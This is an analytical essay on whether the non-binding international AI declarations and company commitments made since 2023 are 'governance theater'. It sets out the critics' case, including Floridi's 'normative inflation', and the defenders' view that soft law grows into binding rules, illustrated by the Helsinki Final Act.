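# Governance theater and symbolic international AI commitments

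## The declarations and codes in question

Governance theater is activity that appears to govern a risk but places little or no constraint on those who create it. Critics have made that charge against a series of statements on artificial intelligence that governments and companies have issued since 2023. The first came in July 2023, when the White House announced promises from seven American AI companies. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about AI safety. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced one or more texts. None of these texts is legally binding. They have different signatories and contain different promises, although people who argue about them often treat them as one thing.

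### Soft law, hard law and who can promise what

Soft law means written norms, such as declarations and voluntary codes of conduct, that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal duty to follow them. Hard law means legally binding rules, such as treaties in force, statutes and regulations.

There is little international hard law on AI. *AI Regulation Globally* (2026), a survey by the law firm RPC, gives as its main example the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, with the United States, Britain and the EU among the first to sign, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. A government that signs such a treaty signals that it means to join, but it takes on the treaty's duties only once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. In many countries, ratification needs a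 vote in parliament. A declaration needs no ratification, so the legal process ends once leaders agree on the wording and the host publishes it.

The effect of a commitment also depends on who signs it. A state can promise other states what it will do itself, such as fund a research body or write a national policy. Endorsing a declaration does not bind companies in its territory; for that, the state needs a domestic statute or regulation. Companies cannot join treaties, but they can publish policies on their own conduct or make promises to a government, which then announces them. The government cannot enforce these promises as contracts, though it can remind companies of them or legislate.

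### 2023: the White House, the G7 and Bletchley Park

The White House commitments of 21 July 2023 are a promise from companies to a government. The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, which survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight undertakings. The companies would:

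- test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information on managing AI risks with one another, governments and academics;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or similar means of marking AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are suited to;
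- give priority to research on societal harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems, cancer and climate change among them.

Officials presented the commitments as an early step. The administration was drafting an executive order at the time and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. It had also consulted 20 other governments and wanted the commitments to support efforts already under way in the G7 and Britain. More companies joined later, and the White House reached another accord in September 2026.

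The G7 effort was the Hiroshima process, which Japan led. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both aim at "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and RPC traces the principles back to an earlier set that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted in 2019. Governments wrote the text and companies are supposed to follow it, which reverses the roles of July.

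Two days later the British summit opened. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out what the signatory states themselves will do. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks while each developed its own policies. The 28 countries included the United States and China. New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024.

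Much of the later vocabulary comes from Bletchley. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bletchley signatories used a slightly wider definition that also included specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. Both definitions are relative, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category as better models appear.

A smaller group agreed on a side statement about testing at Bletchley. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's record of it, says that ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies recognised the importance of governments and developers working together. It is the only 2023 text in which states and companies appear together, and China was not part of it. The summit is also associated with the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Konstantinos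 Komaitis's commentary for DFRLab, *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), counts the institute among the practical results of Bletchley. Other countries founded their own institutes. Some institutes have since changed their names, including Britain's, which is now the AI Security Institute.

### Seoul, May 2024: three texts by three groups

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. "The Seoul commitments" can mean any of three documents.

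| Text | Date | Who made it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support for AI safety institutes and an international network on safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | A plan to identify the point at which risks from frontier AI become severe |
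| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, announced by the British and South Korean governments | A promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces both government texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration was signed by Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, the same governments behind the testing statement at Bletchley. RPC, though a specialist source, mistakenly says that the "institutes" of ten countries signed this declaration. The leaders signed it and promised to support the institutes.

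The ministers' group was nearly the same as the Bletchley list, except that it left out Brazil, China and Ireland and added Mexico and New Zealand. China therefore signed neither of the government texts from Seoul.

One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did sign the third text. The other 15 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, considered this range of signatories the main advance on the White House commitments, because companies from around the world, including both Chinese and American firms, had now accepted the same terms.

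The companies' main promise was to each publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier AI models, by the summit in France. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk counts as intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could reduce the risk far enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the companies defined more narrowly than the Bletchley signatories had, leaving out specialised systems.

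People probably confuse the companies' text with the ministers' because both deal with thresholds for how much risk is too much. The ministers said they would work with companies, academics and civil society to define severe risk, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. The companies said they would each set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government release, distinguishes the two and adds that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", which some had. The leaders merely took note of the companies' commitments in their declaration.

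More organisations later joined the original 16 companies. The British government recorded the additions on 7 February 2025 on its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the summit in France opened.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. As the title suggests, the signatories were concerned with wide access to AI and its environmental impact. By RPC's count, 60 countries signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

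In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in a developing country. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact is dated 19 February, but the Indian government released it on 21 February, a day later than most people had expected, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). This time the United States endorsed the text, as did China. The declaration's main theme is spreading the benefits of AI, and its seven headings include access to computing resources, skills, energy use and security. The Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only references to several voluntary initiatives.

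Reports of how many signed range from 88 to 92. Governments kept joining after the summit had closed, so the total depends on the day. It also mixes countries with international organisations, and some reporters pass over the difference. The sequence can be pieced together from the published lists:

- 88 on 21 February. The Daily Sabah breaks this down into 86 countries and two international organisations.
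- 89 shortly afterwards. This is the total on the list that the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted with the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), and Bangladesh is the addition. DFRLab was still using the figure in early March, when it was out of date.
- 91 on 24 February. India's IT ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the first count, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
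- 92 on the latest list, from the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026), which adds Colombia.

The current total is therefore 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. RPC gave the same total in June 2026.

Companies also made separate promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a name easily confused with that of the Seoul commitments. In the first part, companies undertake to share evidence on how people use AI. In the second, which the Global Government Forum describes in *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments will work on testing how well AI systems perform in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Neither part deals with the severe risks that the Seoul frameworks address.

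### The United Nations track

Alongside the summits, a UN resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all governments can discuss it. Komaitis, in the DFRLab commentary, found it striking that the New Delhi signatories mentioned neither.

The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. At the release, Bengio warned that AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, far more than have signed any of the summit texts. The Co-Chairs' Summary of the meeting sets out the main discussions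 and the points where views seemed to converge, including the need to narrow global divides in AI and to protect children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The summary is the chairs' own account, and governments do not sign it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at the opening about what "any future agreement" would have to contain, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

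The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Switzerland will host the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva the same year.

### Three views of the texts

Critics call these texts theater because they create an appearance of control, let the signatories claim credit for it, and take the place of binding laws. Defenders argue that binding rules begin as non-binding commitments, because governments and companies that have accepted a norm build institutions around it and later write it into law. A third view is that the signatories mostly promised what they would have done anyway, so signing changed little.

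## The case that AI declarations are theater

Most of the ideas behind the charge of theater are older than AI. Political scientists and sociologists developed them while studying price regulators, schools and hospitals, to explain why people keep supporting institutions that achieve little of what they promise.

### Reassurance in place of protection

*Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), by the American political scientist Murray Edelman, tries to explain why few people complain when business regulations meant to protect consumers do little for them. Edelman suggested that such laws reassure the public. Some groups want resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act, but others want a sign that somebody has a threat under control, and a government can give them that sign without moving any resources. Scholars use the term "symbolic politics" for political acts that mainly affect what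 the public feels or believes rather than who gets or does what.

Edelman developed the argument in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), which the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). The book contrasts small, organised groups, such as firms in a regulated industry, with large, unorganised ones, such as the general public. The firms know exactly what they want and can tell whether they are getting it, while the public has only a rough idea of what is going on and responds to signs that the danger has passed. Edelman thought symbolic laws could leave the public worse off than having no law, because people who believe a law protects them stop pushing for protection, and the organised groups can then take more than they otherwise could.

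Edelman's later paper, *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), uses gas and electricity prices as an example. It argues that if unsupervised private utilities raised their prices every year or two, customers would demand public ownership or tight controls. When a state commission approves the same increases, few people protest. They cannot easily work out what prices would have been without the commission, so they assume it must be keeping prices down. Edelman argued that people are most eager to believe in official action when they are anxious about something and the facts are too complicated to check.

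AI fits that description well. Most people cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, let alone whether a summit has made it less so.

A reader of Kling's post challenged his claim that a new American consumer finance agency would offer mere reassurance under Elizabeth Warren, who was helping to set it up. The reader asked why the banks were fighting her if she made no difference. Another reader replied that the fight might be part of the show. Industry opposition is still some evidence that a measure would have an effect, though weak evidence, since companies also fight rules that are merely a nuisance. By that standard, a pledge that companies sign willingly deserves more suspicion than a bill they lobby against.

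### Decoupling

Edelman was interested in what the public believes, while the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan looked inside organisations. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and firms adopt the offices and procedures that society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and funding, whether or not they improve the work. When the procedures get in the way of the work, as they often do, the organisation keeps them on paper while its staff do whatever the job requires.

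Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. The term now covers any lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the intended result. Organisations avoid inspection because it would expose the gap. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often help them by accepting vague goals and official credentials at face value. Governments that sign declarations have a similar reason not to check on one another. A signatory that asked how the others had carried out the Bletchley Declaration would invite the same question about itself.

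Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the gap between policy and practice. Under growing pressure to be accountable, many organisations do carry out their policies, but the policies do not achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell called this a gap between means and ends. Organisations with this gap become more complicated, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their main goals.

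*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes how that happened at a development charity working in Asia, which it identifies only by a pseudonym. The charity's British head office started counting beneficiaries to convince donors that it spent their money well. Staff followed the policy by moving away from advocacy and small experimental projects, because neither produced large numbers. They built more toilets, with hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The charity's director for Asia said that it was a success on the books and a failure in fact.

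The New Delhi summit illustrates each gap. On policy and practice, the signatories endorsed what Fortune described as principles of inclusive, human-centric AI. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) contrasts the summit's language with the host government's conduct. Amnesty accuses India of expanding mass surveillance, and in 2024 it documented how an automated system in the state of Telangana shut thousands of people out of support for food, income and housing. That research identifies a practice India would have to change for its endorsement to mean much, but it predates the declaration and so cannot show that India broke a commitment.

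The summit's effort to include civil society is the better example of decoupling between means and ends. The Indian government set up working groups, gave outside organisations official slots for their events, and admitted the general public. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues held a side event for more than 400 people. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that this participation had little influence on the main agenda or its outcomes. The organisers excluded civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues do not mention decoupling, and as campaigners they have an interest in gaining more influence. Their complaint still resembles the one about the toilets, in that the organisers provided access and could count the people who used it, but the access did not serve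 its purpose.

### Security theater

The security expert Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" in 2003 for measures that appear to do something but don't. One of his examples is the guard in an office lobby who checks photo ID. Schneier (2009) wrote in *Beyond Security Theater* that nobody has ever explained how confirming that a visitor has an ID card makes the building safer. Frightened people want action and politicians want to act, but the measures that work against terrorism, such as intelligence and ordinary police investigation, are mostly invisible and win few votes. Theater also uses up resources that could have gone to those measures.

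Theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are, but Schneier does not object to all of it. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that put electronic tags on newborn babies to prevent kidnapping. The risk in the United States was about 1 in 375,000, so the tags could prevent very little, but they calmed parents who were more frightened than they needed to be.

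Someone who thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated could agree that the Bletchley Declaration is theater and still welcome it. Critics of AI declarations therefore have to show both that the declarations do nothing to reduce the risk and that the risk is larger than the public believes.

### Floridi on normative inflation

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, written after the New Delhi summit, the philosopher Luciano Floridi makes the most detailed case that AI declarations are theater. He does not oppose soft law in general. He has defended it in the past, and he sat on several of the advisory bodies he now criticises.

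Floridi thinks AI has too much governance of one kind, in addition to the shortage that people usually complain about. UN bodies, summits, regional organisations and companies all issue principles, and none has the authority to coordinate or overrule the others. He compares the result to monetary inflation. Printing money without producing more goods makes each note buy less, and issuing declarations without improving anyone's ability to enforce them similarly reduces each one's influence on what people do. The first declaration on a subject may have real influence, and the second may reinforce it, but the tenth or twentieth adds little and may even draw attention to the lack of further progress.

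Floridi admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a declaration backed by credible enforcement keeps its value. He suggests the market for used cars may be a closer match, since buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them.

He then separates two kinds of soft law. Iterative soft law moves towards binding rules through successive drafts. His main example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which followed decades of non-binding frameworks. Substitutive soft law takes the place of enforcement and is an end in itself. To help negotiators tell which kind they are drafting, Floridi proposes four indicators:

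- a sunset clause, which ends the text on a set date, or a mechanism for reviewing it;
- an explicit statement that the text prepares the way for a binding one, with a timeline;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors, rather than general principles for everyone;
- some duty to monitor or report, however small.

In his view, a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though one with all four can still come to nothing if governments lose interest. He judges the best-known AI declarations to be mostly substitutive and makes a partial exception only for the OECD's principles. That exception is awkward for him because he credits the principles' success to the OECD's existing peer reviews and the EU's power to legislate, institutional facts that a negotiator who read only the draft might have missed.

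Floridi's title refers to Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Aesop's villagers stop listening to the boy because he lies to them. In Floridi's version there is a wolf every time, and the villagers stop responding because they have learned that nobody will do anything about it. The institutions lose "performative credibility", the expectation, based on their record, that they will act on what they announce. An institution can lose this and keep its right to govern, just as a person who has broken every promise can still make a new one that people understand but don't rely on.

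Floridi describes three mechanisms behind the loss, which reinforce one another. Attention fatigue sets in when the organisers of every summit call it historic. Legitimacy leakage occurs when people see that powerful actors have not changed their behaviour and start to regard AI governance as a spectacle. Their distrust can spread to technology governance in general. Incentive stagnation means that without binding duties, companies and states have the same reasons to act as before. They lose nothing by taking part and refusing might hurt their reputation, so they sign and change very little.

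Floridi argues partly by analogy. He cites psychological research showing that people pay less attention to warnings after repeated false alarms, but a government watching other governments is in a different position from a person hearing a siren. A closer precedent he gives is the self-regulation of technology companies between 2004 and 2019, when Facebook wrote codes of conduct and Google set up advisory councils, including a short-lived one in 2019. Floridi judges that none of this really changed what the companies' leaders did, and that the remedy was EU law. He accepts that states have different incentives from companies and that the EU's solution may not work internationally.

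A surplus of declarations can build up without anyone planning it, because each organisation issues a text to prove that it is relevant. Floridi calls this structural inflation. In strategic inflation, powerful companies and states deliberately keep the system fragmented so that they can choose the forum or the norms that suit them. An outsider cannot easily tell which of the two produced a given text, since a vague declaration looks the same whether honest negotiators settled for it or lobbyists wanted it.

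Floridi considers the "governance illusion" the most important part of his argument. Like Edelman, he believes the appearance of protection can do more harm than no protection. Campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles and sitting on panels, and when they ask for a law, politicians can answer that governance is already in progress. He points to a similar but contested finding by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway about human rights treaties. The harm falls mostly on people who cannot protect themselves, such as someone refused a loan by an algorithm, who does not have a multinational company's option of choosing the most lenient jurisdiction. Floridi also blames experts who lend their names to such texts. If none of the four indicators has appeared after several drafts, they have grounds to conclude that the process is substitutive, and he thinks they should then withdraw.

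### Other routes to the same verdict

In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues that governments, international organisations and technology companies are competing to write the rules for AI, and that high-profile summits are a symptom of that competition. She warns of a "governance spectacle" in which symbolic gestures hide the need for enforceable rules, and wants summits to lead to treaties.

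Yet she also doubted the one treaty that already existed, the Council of Europe's convention. It is binding, but she found its language vague and its reporting and enforcement arrangements weak. Hard law can be theater too, as in Edelman's own examples, which were statutes and regulators with legal powers. Critics of AI declarations tend to forget this when they treat a binding text as the solution.

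Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* calls the meeting a "pantomime of progress". The organisers moved an international scientific report on AI safety to a side event and gave the main stage to company executives. When the draft statement leaked, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called its omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The British government, which refused to sign, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. Transformer praised the two earlier summits, Bletchley for taking catastrophic risk seriously and Seoul for securing promises on risk thresholds. Floridi, by contrast, puts the texts of all three summits in the same category.

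Amnesty calls the whole series of summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for human rights, and objects that nonbinding agreements bring governments and industry closer together. Hickok and colleagues write that the commitments risk becoming "performative" because the summits have no permanent secretariat and no one tracks progress from one meeting to the next.

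These critics agree more about the problem than about the remedy. Transformer wants governments to deal with the danger of extremely capable systems, while Amnesty wants them to ban technologies that are incompatible with human rights, many of which are already in use. Floridi thinks the agreement rival powers are most likely to reach is a narrow one on catastrophic risk. Such an agreement could fully meet Transformer's complaint without addressing Amnesty's.

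### Does theater require an intention to mislead?

Most of the scholars behind the idea of "theater" do not accuse anyone of bad faith, though the word suggests it. Edelman wrote that political symbols "need not be deliberately deceptive" and that the most powerful ones come from people who believe in them. Meyer and Rowan similarly wrote that the confidence ceremony creates inside organisations is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the best way to get people to do their best in a difficult situation.

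Later fieldwork supports them. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in a study of 17 multinational companies. Among companies under identical pressure, some deliberately let their practices differ from their policies, while in others the gap emerged without anyone planning it.

Ramoglou and colleagues suggest that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while tacitly expecting organisations to adopt it only for show, and that the organisations understand this. Neither side is deceived or confused. The claim covers accounting and auditing but not ethical commitments, so it does not apply directly to AI declarations. Still, diplomats could plausibly all know how little they are committing to when they sign a declaration. They would then not be deceiving one another, and only outsiders would take the text literally.

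A declaration can therefore be theater even if the people who negotiated it were sincere, and critics cannot prove that it is theater by exposing motives. They have to show that the text placed little or no constraint on those who create the risk, which requires looking at what governments and companies did afterwards. Motives matter more when choosing a remedy. Floridi expects that merging institutions would reduce structural inflation directly, because fewer bodies would be competing to issue texts, but would only hinder, rather than stop, those who exploit the confusion on purpose.

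### Can one text reassure the public and alarm experts?

Floridi thinks AI declarations are theater. The public sees a great deal of activity and reasonably assumes that someone is dealing with the problem, while experts and campaigners follow events closely enough to notice that nobody enforces anything, and they become sceptical. Edelman described the same split over American civil rights laws. The laws reassured affluent liberals whose own rights were fairly safe, but not a black man whom the police had beaten after a false arrest, because he knew from experience how the laws worked.

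Two parts of Floridi's argument are hard to reconcile. Legitimacy leakage requires people to notice that governance is a spectacle, while the governance illusion requires them not to, so both cannot be true of the same people at the same time. Perhaps the public is confident at first and loses faith later, or perhaps only informed people lose it. Floridi does not say when the change would come, and he cites no opinion surveys showing that declarations have reassured anyone. The anger over the Paris draft is decent evidence about experts, but there is no matching evidence about the public. People who have never heard of the Seoul Declaration can hardly be reassured by it, and a summit is in the news for only a few days, while the regulators Edelman wrote about were in the news for decades.

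Floridi's point about campaigners is stronger because it does not depend on what the public believes. A small organisation that spends a month on the wording of a declaration cannot spend that month on a bill.

### What would refute Floridi

Floridi expects that successive declarations have made binding agreements less likely, and says that a finding that they made such agreements more likely would prove him wrong. He doubts that anyone will find this. European data protection moved from soft to hard law with the help of a dominant regulator, a specific triggering event and a well-defined subject, and AI mostly lacks all three.

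One reply is that every new system of international rules looks weak at first. Floridi himself raises the example of nuclear technology, where the first atomic explosions took place in 1945, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. He answers that AI advances in months rather than decades, and that the actors best placed to unify the system gain the most from leaving it fragmented. He may be right, but the absence of a global AI treaty so far proves little, because only three years have passed since Bletchley, a quarter of the time between the first bomb and the nuclear agency.

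A treaty that follows a declaration is not proof that the declaration helped. The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature ten months after Bletchley, but it might have done so without the summit. A fair test has to estimate what governments would have agreed to without the declarations. It also has to consider the declarations in order, since Floridi allows that the first may help and the twentieth may hurt. Even if Bletchley were shown to have led to a binding agreement, he could still argue that New Delhi made the next one harder to reach.

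## The case that non-binding commitments grow into binding rules

Defenders of the AI declarations can agree with critics that the texts are vague and that nobody enforces them. But the same was true of some earlier texts that governments later turned into treaties, and of at least one that changed how states behaved without ever becoming law. Scholars were studying how this happens long before the Bletchley summit, mostly in human rights and environmental policy.

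### Why governments choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments choose soft law when it solves their problem better than a treaty would. They rate agreements on obligation (how far the text binds the parties), precision (how exactly it defines what they must do) and delegation (how far a third party, such as a court, may interpret or enforce it). Hard law scores high on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as any score falls. By this measure, even a treaty can be soft if its terms are vague enough, which was Csernatoni's complaint about the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

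The simplest reason to prefer soft law, such as a declaration, is that states can agree on it faster and give up less of their freedom to run their own affairs. Negotiators fight over every clause of a treaty because it will bind their governments, and a parliament may then refuse to ratify the result.

Soft law also lets governments act before they fully understand a problem. A binding rule adopted early may be wrong and hard to change, whereas a declaration lets governments try something, compare results and revise. Soft law also helps unequal states compromise, because it can give weak states some of the restraint they want on strong states while leaving strong states some of the flexibility they want.

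K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on technology governance, applies much of this to AI. Non-binding agreements are faster to adopt than binding ones and easier to adapt as the technology changes, and companies and civil society can take part as well as states. K4DD adds that they attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty, which critics would call their main defect. K4DD also ranks UNESCO as the most influential body in the field, partly because so many countries have adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but the number of adoptions doesn't show what governments did to follow it.

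Abbott and Snidal's reasoning supports starting with soft law on AI, because what AI will do is uncertain. But according to *Hard vs. Soft Law*, a review of the debate by Shaffer and Pollack (2010), they also argue that states tend to want hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and where cheating is both tempting and harmful to everyone else. The temptation to get ahead of a rival by skipping safety measures is therefore a reason to move on to binding rules.

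Abbott and Snidal wrote that soft law is "sometimes designed as a way station to harder legalization" but that states often prefer it for its own sake. Their later work, which Shaffer and Pollack describe, sets out three routes to deeper cooperation, which states can combine. States can sign a binding but general framework treaty and add detail over time, a small group can make an agreement that others join, or a non-binding text can lead to a binding one. Other scholars describe how officials compare their policies, review one another's work and come to trust one another during this process. Once officials are less uncertain about the problem, they may be ready to write down a rule.

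Shaffer and Pollack think this account leaves out power. Much of the theory assumes that all states want the same agreement and fear only that others will cheat, which monitoring can fix. Often, though, states agree that a common rule would be better than none but disagree about whose rule it should be, because each wants the others to do the adjusting. They expect soft law to develop smoothly into hard law mainly where powerful states have few disagreements. When powerful states do disagree, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food, they take their case to whichever forum suits them and may promote a soft-law text to weaken existing hard law.

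### How a norm spreads

Abbott and Snidal mostly assume that states know what they want. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) ask how states come to want something new. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and argue that successful norms pass through three stages.

In the first stage that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, individuals they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from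 and, in most cases, rules that spell out what counts as a violation.

If the entrepreneurs win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, some eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention launched the American campaign, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for banning anti-personnel mines spread much faster. About 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, and 124 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that they ratified it, but the treaty only opened for signature that month.) Some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, so support from Britain and France, which both produced mines, counted for more than support from a country that produced none.

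The second stage is the norm cascade, in which states adopt the norm quickly, often with no pressure at home. Their motives differ from Dunant's. Governments want to fit in with their peers and to look legitimate to other states and their own citizens, and their leaders want to be well thought of. In the last stage, officials take the norm for granted, as most people now do with women's right to vote, and follow it out of habit or professional training.

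Meyer and Rowan blamed similar motives for decoupling. An organisation that adopts a policy to look legitimate may never carry it out, and Finnemore and Sikkink accept that many norms never reach the tipping point. The two theories differ over what happens after a commitment is signed. In a norm cascade, campaigners, international organisations and other governments keep up the pressure by publicising the gap between what a state has said and what it does.

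Finnemore and Sikkink also explain that we can detect a norm while states are still breaking it by looking for their excuses. When the United States explained why it needed to keep using mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act, the case that defenders of soft law cite most often, began as a Soviet diplomatic success. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had pressed hard for a European security conference, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*. Hundreds of diplomats worked on the text for nearly three years. The conference concluded on 1 August 1975, and the CSCE's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) lists 35 participating states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union. Albania was the only communist state in Europe that did not take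 part.

The negotiators sorted the issues into groups called baskets. The first held principles on relations between states, such as the inviolability of frontiers and non-interference in internal affairs, but also respect for human rights. The second dealt with trade, science and the environment. *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* describes the third as a set of practical measures: reuniting families, allowing marriages between citizens of different countries, and improving the working conditions of journalists. Freedom of movement was the hardest issue, according to *Heresy from Lesser Voices* in the London Review of Books, because Soviet officials rightly saw that it was incompatible with their closed system.

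The OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, calls the Final Act politically binding, but it is not a treaty, and by its own terms it is not eligible for the UN's register of treaties. According to *How Russia Can Learn From Helsinki*, an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, the Soviet side gave ground on human rights in exchange for Western acceptance of its borders and sphere of influence. William Korey writes that Moscow also hoped to reduce the American presence in Europe, while Washington feared that it might be betraying the peoples of Eastern Europe. Most observers assumed that non-interference would win if it ever clashed with human rights.

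Two procedural clauses turned out to matter a great deal. In one, each state promised to publish the text and make it widely known, so Soviet newspapers printed it and Soviet citizens could read what their government had signed. The other dealt with follow-up, and the negotiators disagreed about how much there should be. According to an American government paper in the Ford Library Museum, they compromised on preparatory work by experts in early 1977 and a meeting of senior officials later that year to review what had been achieved and discuss whether to meet again.

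In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a handful of other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence that the Soviet government was breaking its promises on matters such as emigration, religion and the treatment of political prisoners, and sent reports to the other signatory governments. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia set up similar groups.

Czechoslovak dissidents issued Charter 77 in January 1977, after the authorities prosecuted members of an underground rock band. The playwright Václav Havel was one of its first three spokesmen. The signatories said they were not forming a political opposition, only asking the government to respect what it had already accepted. They cited the Final Act and two UN human rights covenants that Czechoslovakia had ratified. People who tell the story as a triumph of soft law tend to leave out that the covenants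 were legally binding.

Dissidents could report violations, but they needed someone powerful to raise them. Millicent Fenwick, a member of the US House of Representatives, met some of them on a visit to the Soviet Union in August 1975 and proposed a commission to monitor the Final Act when she returned. Congress created it in 1976 despite the objections of the Ford administration, which did not want legislators interfering in its diplomacy. The US Helsinki Commission held hearings, published the dissidents' reports and sent members to the review meetings.

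The first of these meetings opened in Belgrade in October 1977. The American delegation raised individual cases, which annoyed the Soviet side and some American allies, and the closing document did not mention human rights. The next meeting, in Madrid, lasted from 1980 to 1983. The participants did not agree on a procedure for handling such cases until the Vienna meeting, which ran from 1986 to January 1989. Under that procedure, any state could demand information from another about a particular case and bring it to the attention of all the others.

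### What Helsinki contributed to 1989

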